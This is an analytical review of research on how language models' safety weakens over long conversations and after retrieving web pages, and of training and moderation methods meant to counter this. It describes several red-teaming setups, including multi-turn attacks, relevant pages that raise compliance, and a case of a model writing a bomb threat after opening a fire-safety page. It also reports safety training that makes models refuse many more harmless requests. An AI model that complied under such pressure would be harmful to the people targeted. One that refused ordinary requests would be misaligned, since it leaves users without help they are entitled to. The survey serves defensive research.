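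Every model received the same user messages, which makes the differences between models easier to interpret than if a simulated user had adapted to each reply. The differences were large. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 throughout and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9, while several models specialised in medicine were below 4 by the third reply. A decline over three user messages is therefore not inevitable, though the test was much shorter than Salmani and Lewis's.

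The ratings are more reliable for comparing models than for judging single replies. The two judges' average ratings of the models correlated at 0.975, but their ratings of individual replies correlated at only 0.643.

### Conversations with images

*SafeMT*, by Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), varies the length of the conversation more systematically. The benchmark has 2,000 harmful requests with images. For each one, the researchers used language models to help write conversations of two, four, six and eight turns, where a turn is one user message plus the assistant's reply. The table gives the attack success rate for five of the 17 models they tested. Most of these models are now dated.

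| Model | Single request | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| InternVL3 78B | 12.7% | 22.1% | 39.5% | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

Single requests and two-turn conversations differ in more than length, because the researchers also used known attack methods when they wrote the conversations. The increase from two to eight turns is better evidence of an effect of length. It ranges from about 8 to 23 points across all 17 models, although five models had slightly lower rates at six turns than at four.

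Zhu and colleagues wrote both sides of the conversations and edited out the assistant's refusals, so a tested model continued from cooperative replies that it might never have given. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often a real conversation would go wrong, but it provides evidence about causes. Attacks succeeded more often in the longer conversations even though the user could not adapt and the model had made no concessions of its own.

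The researchers offer three possible reasons: models lose track of their safety rules, a harmful request is harder to recognise when spread over several messages, and models imitate the cooperative replies already in the conversation. They did not test these reasons separately. They could have tested the last one by keeping the refusals in half of the conversations.

### Children's questions

A model's replies can also decline in quality by becoming too cautious. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) studied how models respond to children aged 7 to 11. A language model played a child who asked five questions in a row, for example about an unfamiliar phrase that older pupils had used at school. Another model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safe content, age-appropriate language and emotional support.

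Ratings fell most steeply for smaller and older models, including two Llama models, and were more stable for recent models such as Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling a model the child's age improved its replies but did not significantly change how fast the replies got worse.

The largest reported drop, 0.959 points, overstates the decline because it compares the first reply with the worst of the four that followed. Some drop would appear even if quality varied only at random, since the worst of four ratings is usually below average. If the standard deviation were about 0.3 points, the expected drop would also be about 0.3. Arif and colleagues also found a decline when they fitted a straight line to the ratings, which avoids this problem.

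The ratings fell mainly because the models increasingly gave generic refusals and less emotional support, rather than because of harmful content. For a child who has asked about something frightening, "I can't help with that" may be a bad answer, but it would count as safe in an attack success rate. In Salmani and Lewis's study, the models instead became too willing to comply, so long conversations don't affect every model in the same way.

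### Real conversations without an attacker

Simulated users may behave differently from real ones. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations from people who let them be collected anonymously in exchange for free access. It tested for social harms, such as flattering users, claiming to have human experiences or presenting the assistant as a replacement for human relationships.

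Most of the benchmark covers only the first message of a conversation. The researchers also tested models on 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply had been fine but a later one had not. Sixteen models replied to each user message, given the real conversation up to that point. All 15 models that took both tests did worse on the longer conversations. The best, Grok 4.7, broke at least one rule in 39% of them, compared with 32% of the opening messages.

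This increase is not evidence that later replies were worse. The researchers count a rule as broken if any reply in the conversation breaks it, and they note that having several replies partly explains the higher rates. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the individual checks on opening messages. If it had the same chance of failing a check in each of two independent replies, it would fail

1 − (1 − 0.138)² ≈ 26%

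of the checks in a two-turn conversation. Its actual rate was 20.1%, although some conversations were longer. For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives 35%, and its actual rate was 24.0%.

That doesn't prove the models remained equally safe either, because the replies in a conversation are not independent and the researchers chose conversations with a harmless start. Comparing the failure rates for first, second and third replies to equally difficult messages would be more informative.

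### What developers have said

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Huang, Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI and two academic studies as reporting that harmful social behaviour becomes more common as conversations grow longer. They also describe a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. According to the complaint, he first used it for homework and later began to confide in it. The family's allegations are not court findings, and a single case cannot show whether the length of the conversations made the replies worse.

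When a developer publishes a safety figure for long conversations, readers need to know whether it counts safe replies or safe conversations. If 95% of replies are safe and each reply is independent, only about 7% of conversations with 51 replies will contain no unsafe replies. A rate of 95% per conversation would be far better. Readers also need to know how many messages the conversations contained and how the user behaved. A model may do well in long, friendly conversations but badly with a user who keeps repeating a harmful request.

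Salmani and Lewis recommend that developers monitor whole conversations instead of checking each message separately. A monitor could detect that a user has pursued the same harmful goal for twenty messages, even if the latest message looks harmless. Developers can also train models on whole conversations, since much safety training uses single requests.

### Does the training data matter?

None of these experiments varied the pre-training data. The researchers tested finished models that differ in size, safety training and many other ways, so their results cannot show whether pre-training on more harmful text makes a model more or less safe with a persistent user.

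Liu and colleagues come closest by comparing models before and after further training. II-Medical, a family of medical models, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3. On the medical conversations, the smaller Qwen3 model had a safety score of 5.60, and its medical version scored 4.50. For the larger model, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85. The medical training may have weakened the models' safety in general, as benign fine-tuning often does, without making them decline faster over a conversation. The comparison also had no control with the same amount of further training on another subject.

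Researchers could run a better test with models like those that Li and colleagues pre-trained with different amounts of 4chan text. They could give the models the same safety training, then put each through long conversations with the same prewritten user messages. If the models were equally safe at the first reply but became less safe at different rates, the pre-training data would be the likely cause. A model that recognises toxic text more easily might detect sooner that a conversation has become harmful, but it might also continue in the same tone more readily.

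## Web pages retrieved during a task

When an assistant searches the web, the pages it finds become part of its context, so harmful text can enter a conversation without coming from the user or the model's earlier replies. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that retrieved pages make models comply with more harmful requests, sometimes even when the pages warn against what the user wants to do. The effect depends heavily on whether a page is about the subject of the request, and it varies a lot between models.

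### How pages get into the context

In the simplest design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software automatically searches a collection of documents using the user's own words and places the best matches next to the question before the model answers. It does this whether or not the question is harmless.

A search agent's instructions describe a search tool, which the model can use by writing a query in a set format. The software runs the query and appends the results to the model's context, and the model then searches again or answers. Because the model writes the query, it can refuse without searching or look for something safer than the user asked for. For example, if a user asks how to secretly track a partner's phone, the model might look up the law on stalking. Users can also paste a link, and the model then fetches a page that it did not choose.

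### Harmful replies with and without search

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and Llama's rate in those cases was still 7.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with harmless paragraphs.

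When An and colleagues read some of the unsafe replies, they found that models had used harmless information for harmful purposes. One model turned a text about police attaching GPS trackers to cars into advice on escaping a pursuit. Other replies contained harmful details from the models' own knowledge, although the models were instructed to use only the paragraphs.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic retrieval with search agents. The table shows what share of replies a judge labelled harmful on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

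| Model | No search | Pages added automatically | Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

Mistral-NeMo's rise from 1.9% to 11.2% means about 35 harmful replies instead of 6. The rise is too large and too consistent over three runs to be chance, but it did not appear in every model or test. The largest Qwen model was no more harmful as a search agent than without search. On WildTeaming, whose requests use tricks such as role-play, Mistral-NeMo's rate was about 55% with or without search.

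Automatic retrieval was less safe than the search agent for all three Qwen models, probably because the agent could skip the search. On plain harmful requests, replies without a search were the least harmful, and those that followed an unsafe query were the most harmful. This doesn't prove that searching causes the harm, because models may be more likely to search on requests they were already likely to answer.

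*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in refusals. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks, five models refused 75% to 90% of the time without retrieval and 57% to 68% as agents with access to Wikipedia. Yu and colleagues conclude that broader access makes models less safe, but the open web was not consistently worse than Wikipedia on this test. For example, Qwen2.5 3B refused 62% of requests with Wikipedia and 67% or 72% with the web, depending on the agent software.

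Refusal rates fell less in larger models. With access to Wikipedia, the refusal rate on SafeArena fell by 58 percentage points for the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and by 21 points for the largest (27 billion).

### Pages that warn against the request

None of these experiments controlled what the pages said about the harmful subject. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did, in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, using a test framework called AgentReveal. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. GPT-4 rated each page's relevance to the request from 1 to 5, and its stance from 1 (opposes the request, for instance with warnings or counterarguments) to 5 (directly provides what the user wants).

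The researchers tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters in four conditions:

- no page
- the text of a page pasted into the prompt
- a harmful request with a link, which the model has to open before answering
- a harmless instruction to open the link, followed by the harmful request in the next message

All conditions that included a web page used saved copies, so the text was the same each time. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies rated 3 or higher counted as successful attacks.

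When the model opened the link as part of the harmful request, the average harm score was 2.66, compared with 1.80 without a page. The attack success rate rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Pages that provided what the user wanted raised the harm score most, to 2.91, but even pages that opposed the request raised it to 2.25.

Nawal and colleagues describe this last result as a 25% increase in harmful compliance. This is a relative increase in the average score (0.45 is 25% of 1.80), so it does not mean that models complied with 25 more requests in every 100. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the ratings ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same change would be a 56% increase.

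The true effect may be smaller than the published average of 0.45 points. The researchers also calculated a confidence interval for each model by resampling the requests, and the midpoints of these intervals average about 0.26 points. For all four Qwen models, the published difference lies outside the model's interval. One possible reason is that only 281 of the 320 requests had an opposing page, so the two averages may cover different requests. The intervals show a clear increase for five models, but not for Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B or the largest Qwen model.

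Six commercial models also scored higher with opposing pages, but the increase was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest increase, at 0.61 points. These averages leave out requests for copyrighted text, on which opposing pages lowered the scores of four of the six models by 1.75 to 3.38 points. The researchers excluded these requests because pages about copyright enforcement rarely discuss the requested work itself.

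### Why the subject of a page matters

In one example, a user asks Qwen2.5 14B to write a bomb threat. The model refuses when it hasn't opened a web page. After opening a fire-safety page on how to evacuate a building and report a threat, it writes the bomb threat in full, although the page doesn't contain one.

To test whether the pages had to be relevant, Nawal and colleagues replaced them with pages on other subjects and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The average score fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the score without a page. With opposing pages on other subjects, the score was 1.70.

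The replacement pages dealt with harmful subjects (malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a security flaw in Linux), and some contained instructions. But a page about making a drug apparently does little to make a model write a bomb threat, so how well a page matched the request mattered more than how harmful it was.

This is difficult for developers, because returning only irrelevant pages would be safer but would make the search useless.

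### Missing facts, summarising or length

Retrieved pages could weaken safety by supplying facts that the model lacks. They could also shift the model from judging a request to summarising sources, or weaken refusals simply by making the context longer. Comparing pages that contain the answer, pages on the same subject without it, and unrelated pages helps separate these explanations.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) made this comparison in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, using 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles answer. They gave the models the documents directly, so search quality could not affect the results. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer.

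| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same subject, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Correct answers can be harmless, so the researchers also had three safety classifiers label each reply and used the majority label. For every model, the share of unsafe replies was highest when the documents included the answer and lowest when they were unrelated. Supplying facts clearly matters, as it did for the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

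Documents on the same subject that lacked the answer made Qwen noticeably less safe and Phi slightly less safe. The other three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer. These results agree with those of Nawal and colleagues on the models both studies tested, although the two studies seem to contradict each other. Qwen2.5 7B became less safe in both when given relevant pages that lacked the answer. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change with opposing pages in AgentReveal either.

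When opposing pages do raise harm, they seem to do so by prompting the model to use what it already knows, rather than by supplying facts it lacks. Nawal and colleagues examined such cases in two Qwen models and found that 88% to 90% of the three-word sequences in the replies did not appear in the page. The replies usually shared more words with what the same model wrote when its refusals were disabled than with the page. Qwen2.5 14B had an average harm score of 4.15 on requests it could answer with its refusals disabled, compared with 2.25 on the others. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pre-training data might therefore prevent this kind of harm, but not the harm from pages that contain the answer.

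The results for unrelated pages suggest that length is not the main cause. Nawal and colleagues estimated the probability that a reply would begin with a typical refusal word. They used 50 requests for each Qwen model on which an opposing page had increased harm. The table shows the averages.

| Page | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page on the subject | 18% | 30% |
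| Same page with the harmful terms replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 77% | 79% |

The unrelated page lowered the probability slightly, so length or the act of opening a page may have a small effect. Most of the drop came from the words that tied the page to the harmful subject. The drop is probably larger than it would be for typical requests, because the researchers chose requests where the page had made a difference.

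Unrelated pages can also make a model look safer than it is. If a model tries to answer a question about explosives from an article about trees, it may say only that the article doesn't cover the subject, without objecting to the request. Nawal and colleagues avoided this problem in another test. They had six models open Wikipedia's article on bicycles, then sent the harmful request without mentioning the article. The average score was 1.74, close to the same models' 1.80 without a page. An ordinary article does not seem to weaken refusals much, though a context of hundreds of pages might.

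The evidence on summarising is less direct. Yu and colleagues propose that retrieved text leads a model to treat a request as a task of combining information, and that instructions to search and answer might override its safety training. They tested a Llama 3.2 agent that retrieved one Wikipedia document, then one that searched up to four times and retrieved ten documents each time. Most of the loss of safety occurred with a single document. With better search queries, the agent found 49.7% of the relevant documents instead of 16.8%, but it became no less safe and was often slightly safer.

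Yu and colleagues conclude that the decline is largely independent of the retrieved content, but their results support only the narrower claim that it depended little on the number of documents or the accuracy of the search. They measured search accuracy on fact-checking questions, not on the harmful requests, and never replaced the documents with unrelated ones. The agents also had different instructions from the model without retrieval, which could have caused part of the decline. Testing a model with the agents' instructions but empty search results would show how much.

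The number of documents may matter more for other models. An and colleagues also found that one document was enough to change a model's behaviour, but that adding more tended to produce more unsafe replies.

Instructions to use a source cannot be the whole explanation, because AgentReveal's unrelated pages came with the same instruction to answer "based on the content". Such instructions may still matter when the page contains something relevant to summarise. Researchers could test this by putting a relevant page in the context and then sending the harmful request without an instruction to use the page.

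### When the model opens the page

The same page did more harm when the model opened it in response to the harmful request (average score 2.66) than when it was already in the context, either because the researchers had pasted the text into the prompt (2.47) or because the model had opened the page in an earlier turn (2.44). Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias. They suggest that by opening the page, the model has already begun to carry out the request and is less likely to refuse.

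A separate message also lengthens the conversation before the harmful request, which might itself affect refusals. To test this, the researchers added a harmless greeting before the combined request. This lowered the score by 0.10 points, while opening the page in the earlier turn lowered it by 0.29 in the same test, so the extra turn accounts for at most about a third of the benefit.

Separating the two steps adds little overhead and did not make the models less useful. On a small set of trivia questions, average accuracy rose from 68.5% to 85.0%, perhaps because the models could read the page before they had to answer. But separating the steps does not work for every model. DeepSeek-V3 became more harmful, and all eight open-weight models still had higher harmfulness scores than they did without a page.

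### Filters and safety instructions

Filtering the pages does not help much, which is expected if harmless pages can cause harm. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged only 19% of the opposing pages in AgentReveal and 39% of those that directly provided what the user wanted. Replacing pages with short summaries reduced the increase in harm by about a third.

Checking the finished replies worked better. With Llama Guard, the attack success rate for models that opened a page fell from 46.4% to 5.1%, close to the 3.6% for models without a page. But the filter also blocked 21% to 25% of the acceptable replies.

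Yu and colleagues instead told their agents to consider safety before searching and to check their answers afterwards. The results were mixed, though they describe the approach as a failure. With one web agent, Llama 3.2's refusal rate on SafeArena rose from 61% to 82%, the same as without retrieval. Mistral's rose from 47% to 67%, still well below its 86% without retrieval.

### Training a search agent to be safer

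Zhan and colleagues first trained agents only to answer questions correctly, using reinforcement learning on 79,168 trivia questions. The agents became more accurate but also more harmful. They also searched more often, which may have contributed to the harm, but benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals even in models that don't search. Testing the trained models with the search tool switched off would help separate the two possible causes.

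The researchers' remedy, SafeSearch, mixes the trivia questions with 12,204 harmful requests. The agent gets a reward for each correct trivia answer. On a harmful request, it gets a penalty for an unsafe reply and a reward for a safe one. The reward is larger if the safe reply is also helpful, for instance by explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative. The agent also gets a small reward for each safe search query and a larger penalty for each unsafe one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

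| Test | Before training | Trained for accuracy only | SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | 27.3% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful replies, Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark | 29.1% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
| Harmful replies, WildTeaming | 83.9% | 87.3% | 1.9% |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Correct answers, HotpotQA | 28.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| Correct answers, Bamboogle | 30.7% | 38.7% | 40.8% |

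SafeSearch cut harmful replies by more than 90% on all three tests without making the agent less accurate. The 3-billion-parameter model improved less. When trained only for accuracy, its rate of harmful replies was 63.5% on StrongREJECT and 88.6% on WildTeaming, and SafeSearch lowered these rates to 15.0% and 48.9%.

Safe replies to harmful requests also became more helpful on two of the tests. On StrongREJECT, their average helpfulness rating rose from 2.24 to 2.65 on a scale from 1 to 4. On WildTeaming, it fell from 2.88 to 2.16, although the trained agent's safe replies there include replies to many requests that it had answered unsafely before training.

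Even without the reward for safe queries, training with only a reward for safe replies and a penalty for unsafe ones reduced harmful replies to between 0.2% and 3.0%. But it made the agent less helpful, with average ratings of 1.4 to 1.8. Once the researchers rewarded helpfulness, leaving out the reward for safe queries made the agent less safe, and 5.8% of its replies on StrongREJECT were harmful.

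Blocking unsafe queries lowered the accuracy-trained agent's harmful rate on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it even less, to 35.2%. Unsafe queries may therefore be more a sign that a model will comply than the cause of its compliance.

Much of SafeSearch's success may come from searching less. On StrongREJECT, the agent trained for accuracy searched on 68.6% of the requests, while the SafeSearch agent searched on 4.9%. Not searching is a sensible way to handle harmful requests, but it means the agent was rarely tested with a relevant page in its context. It could still receive such pages without searching if a user pasted a link or a company's software added pages automatically. Testing SafeSearch agents on AgentReveal's pages would show whether they still refuse with those pages in context.

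The published tests have other gaps. GPT-OSS-20B judged safety in the tests and seems to have also provided the safety rewards in training, so the agent may have learned to produce answers that this particular model rates as safe. Trivia questions cannot show whether the agent now refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects. All the searches used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less harmful material than the open web.

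## Safety training on whole conversations

Zhan and colleagues made search agents safer by training them in the situation where they had failed. Developers can do the same for conversations by training a model on whole dialogues. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this greatly reduced harmful replies, but several of the trained models also refused many more harmless requests.

### Why refusals may not carry over

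Most safety training shows a model one harmful request and teaches it to refuse. This gives the model little practice in refusing a request that comes after the assistant has already answered five related questions.

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness in safety training, which mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A reply that starts with "I can't" usually remains a refusal, but after a compliant opening the model continues much as the base model would. When the assistant has been helpful for several turns, another compliant opening is the natural continuation.

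Several messages can also be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Suppose a user asks which security questions banks use on the phone, then whether a caller who knows the answers can reset a customer's password. Somebody worried about fraud might ask both, so the assistant should answer in general terms. The user then asks for a cheerful quiz for their grandmother about her first pet, her school and her mother's maiden name. After the first two messages, the quiz looks like a way to collect the answers to her bank's security questions. The assistant should leave those questions out, and it could explain how relatives can get authorised access to an account. A model cannot learn to respond this way if its training includes only the quiz request by itself.

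In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well safety training on single requests carries over to dialogues. They trained models on 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful reply, then tested them in dialogues. On Llama 3.1 8B, none of seven existing training methods changed the average attack success rate by more than 2 percentage points from its original 59.9%. On Qwen3.6 27B, every method they compared raised the rate, from 47% to between 55% and 59%.

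### Judging a reply by how the conversation ends

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained two older assistants, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B, on conversations with a simulated user. Their method works as follows:

1. A second model plays a user with a harmful goal and talks to the assistant for up to five rounds.
2. Where the assistant gives a harmful reply, the researchers get a safer alternative, at first by adding a safety instruction and later by having the assistant try again.
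3. Both versions of the conversation continue separately to the end.
4. A reward model scores each finished conversation for harmlessness and helpfulness.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the reply that led to the better ending.

The researchers did this three times with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts each time, and trained the simulated user as well.

For two replies A and B at the same point in a conversation, the training aims for

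log(p′(A) / p(A)) − log(p′(B) / p(B)) = η × (R(A) − R(B)).

Here p and p′ are the probabilities of a reply before and after the update, R is the score of the finished conversation, and η sets the size of the change. If A leads to a score of 0.8, B leads to 0.2 and η is 1, the right side is 0.6. The update should then multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 1.8.

An early reply can therefore score lower because of harm that comes later. In the bank conversation, a detailed answer about password resets might score badly if the assistant goes on to write the quiz. Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last reply would leave a model poorly prepared, because harm builds up over a conversation. Their method used about 20% more tokens than last-reply training, including the tokens used to generate the extra conversations.

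### Rewarding only the last reply

Ma and colleagues take the opposite view and reward only the final turn during reinforcement learning. Early replies in an attack are usually harmless and easy to get right, so rewarding them could distract from the one that matters. At every turn, their assistant writes an assessment of what the user wants, a decision to comply or refuse, and the reply.

The simpler version needs no judge, because each training conversation comes either from a harmful goal or from a collection of ordinary chats, and that source determines the right decision. The model gets a reward of 1 if its last decision is right and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. Half of the conversations are harmless, and Ma and colleagues matched the two kinds in length and style so that the model couldn't use either to tell them apart.

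The decisions for the bank conversation should be "comply", "comply" and "refuse". The reward does not check whether the reply matches the decision, but when the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training. In a second version, a safety classifier judges the reply, and the model may also choose to redirect the user to something safe, which would suit the grandmother's quiz better than a flat refusal.

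Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, count every reply but give extra weight to the worst. They trained models that process images as well as text, using a simulated user that adapts to each reply. The reward for a conversation is

λ × (lowest reward of any turn) + (1 − λ) × (average reward),

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, turns worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of only 0.37, although their average is 0.63. Three turns worth 0.6 would give 0.6, so the model cannot make up for one dangerous reply with two excellent ones.

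For the larger of two models (7 billion parameters), the average safety score rose from 24.7 to 64.9 out of 100 on dialogues and from 56.2 to 87.9 on single requests. Helpfulness also improved on both. These gains come from the whole programme, which also included supervised training on 12,934 dialogues, so they do not show how much the reward formula contributed.

### Getting more from single requests

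TRACE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, uses no dialogues at all. It assigns credit to the tokens within a safe reply, comparing the original model with a copy whose refusals have been disabled. For each token, r is the logarithm of its probability in the original model minus the logarithm of its probability in the copy. A token's credit also includes part of the credit of the tokens after it:

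G(j) = r(j) + λ × G(j + 1)

Suppose a reply consists of "I" with r = 1.2 and "cannot" with r = 2. With λ = 0.5, "cannot" gets a credit of 2 and "I" gets 1.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2. "I" now counts for more than "cannot", although "cannot" is the clearer sign of a refusal. In the harmful reply, TRACE suppresses selected tokens and their likely substitutes.

The average attack success rate in dialogues depends heavily on λ. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 43.6% with λ = 0, 27.1% with λ = 0.5 and 40.3% with λ = 0.9.

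Li and colleagues also derive conditions under which single-request training should carry over. Under their assumptions, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation is at most

[1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L.

B measures the original model's risk in the situations that arise, and ρ is the share of that risk in situations with the same harmful intent as a training request. Training suppresses harmful tokens on those requests by a factor of e^Δ, ε allows for differences between a request and a dialogue, and L is any new risk elsewhere. If ρ is 0.8, training cuts that share of the risk to a tenth, and the differences double what remains, the first term is 36% of B. If ρ is 0.2 and the other values are the same, it is 84%. The bank conversation could fall outside the share ρ if no training request resembles its intent.

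The formula calculates B on the trained model's conversations. The original model might have had different conversations, so the formula does not prove that the trained model is safer.

### Gains and costs

The table shows results before and after training. The first two columns give the share of harmful replies or successful attacks. Harmless refusals are refusals of requests from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can sound dangerous.

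| Method and model | Single requests | Dialogues | Harmless refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA, Zephyr 7B | 24.5% → 11.5% | 41.2% → 18.8% | 28.3% → 23.1% | 6.76 → 6.78 |
| MTSA, Llama 2 7B | 21.5% → 10.4% | 39.4% → 15.4% | 34.0% → 25.2% | 5.64 → 5.57 |
| MTSA, Llama 3.1 8B, repeated by Ma and colleagues | – | 40.1% → 30.8% | 10.0% → 10.8% | 66.3% → 66.4% |
| MTSA, Qwen3 8B, repeated by Ma and colleagues | – | 53.9% → 15.2% | 7.2% → 38.4% | 65.0% → 64.2% |
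| ShallowDefend without a judge, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 40.1% → 9.6% | 10.0% → 20.4% | 66.3% → 66.8% |
| ShallowDefend without a judge, Qwen3 8B | – | 53.9% → 6.6% | 7.2% → 26.4% | 65.0% → 64.6% |
| TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6% → 3.3% | 59.9% → 27.1% | 5.5% → 17.2% | 67.8% → 66.7% |

For general ability, the first two rows give scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, the rows from Ma and colleagues give an average of six tests, and the last row gives MMLU. TRACE's single requests used the GCG attack. The dialogue tests also differ, so only the four rows from Ma and colleagues allow a direct comparison between methods.

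General ability hardly changed, but over-refusal often got much worse. On a second test of harmless requests, training with ShallowDefend raised the refusal rate from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to reconcile with both models refusing more than half of these requests.

MTSA's effect on over-refusal is unclear. Guo and colleagues report a decrease for both models in their table but a 5.62% increase in their text. When Ma and colleagues repeated the method, Qwen refused five times as many harmless requests as before. They used different training data, and researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, but MTSA evidently does not keep over-refusal low for every model.

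Another reason for some caution about the TRACE results is that the published attack rates for the original Llama 3.1 8B and the original Qwen3.5 27B are identical to two decimal places on all seven kinds of dialogue attack. This is almost certainly a copying error, and some figures for the rival methods also repeat across models. The comparison between versions of TRACE with different λ does not depend on the repeated figures.

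### Longer conversations and unfamiliar users

MTSA also made Zephyr more resistant to two kinds of simulated users from other research groups, neither of which was used in its training. The attack success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% for one and from 57.5% to 19.5% for the other.

The evidence that this training works in long conversations is weaker. MTSA trained on at most five rounds, and its simulated user became less effective in longer conversations because it could not plan that far ahead, so it would be a poor test of whether the assistant stays safe for fifty rounds. TRACE's gains extended from single requests to dialogues, but the most effective automated attacker still succeeded against its five trained models 54% of the time on average. Hu and colleagues trained and tested on conversations of up to ten turns and report that the remaining failures came later in the conversation,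 so some of the training may delay harmful replies instead of preventing them.

ShallowDefend works less well against human attackers than against simulated ones, so testing it only on simulated attacks would have made the problem look nearly solved. When its Llama model was trained without a judge, the share of safe replies rose to 98.8% on simulated attacks similar to those in training, but only from 38.0% to 58.5% on conversations written by people. The version trained with a judge reached 71.1% on the human-written conversations.

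Ma and colleagues' training conversations also end with the decisive request, so they give the model little training in recovering after an unsafe reply. Testing these models on Salmani and Lewis's 51-reply conversations before and after training would show whether they can recover, and whether the decline in safety over turns stops or only slows.

### Judging the whole conversation

A developer can leave the assistant unchanged and have a second model read the conversation. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a moderator, STREAM, in *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*. Human annotators labelled every turn of 2,177 conversations for harmful intent, with a category and a severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote an explanation for each label, and the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce the explanations and warnings.

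When STREAM detects a danger, it adds a warning to the user's latest message, and the assistant decides how to respond. In the bank conversation, the quiz request would include a note about the two earlier questions. STREAM's training is supervised, with annotators' judgments for each turn, so there is no reward to distribute over the turns.

STREAM lowered the average attack success rate in dialogues with GPT-4.1 from 83.3% to 40.7%, a relative reduction that Kuo and colleagues report as 51.2%. The same small model without training on the labelled conversations lowered the rate only to 79.3%, so that training made a real difference. The best existing moderator they tested lowered it to 66.0%. STREAM helped other assistants less. For example, it lowered the rate for o4-mini from 84.7% to 58.0%.

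The average also combines very different results for different attackers. STREAM reduced GPT-4.1's failure rate from 88% to 18% against one attacker, but only from 100% to 90% against another. These rates count only replies with the worst possible harm score, so they leave out partly harmful replies. With STREAM, GPT-4.1's MMLU accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.2%, perhaps because the moderator sometimes added warnings to harmless exam questions.

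Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, use the second model to choose between possible replies. At each turn, the assistant writes several guesses about the user's intention. A small trained scorer, called a critic, favours the guess likely to lead to the best results over the rest of the conversation. The assistant then writes several replies based on that guess, and another critic helps select one.

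The critic for the guesses learns by comparing its prediction with

reward for this turn + γ × predicted value of the next turn,

where γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A turn can earn one point for a safe reply and another for helping a harmless user. A guess can therefore get credit for a good outcome several turns later, and a critic that always favoured refusals would lose points with honest users.

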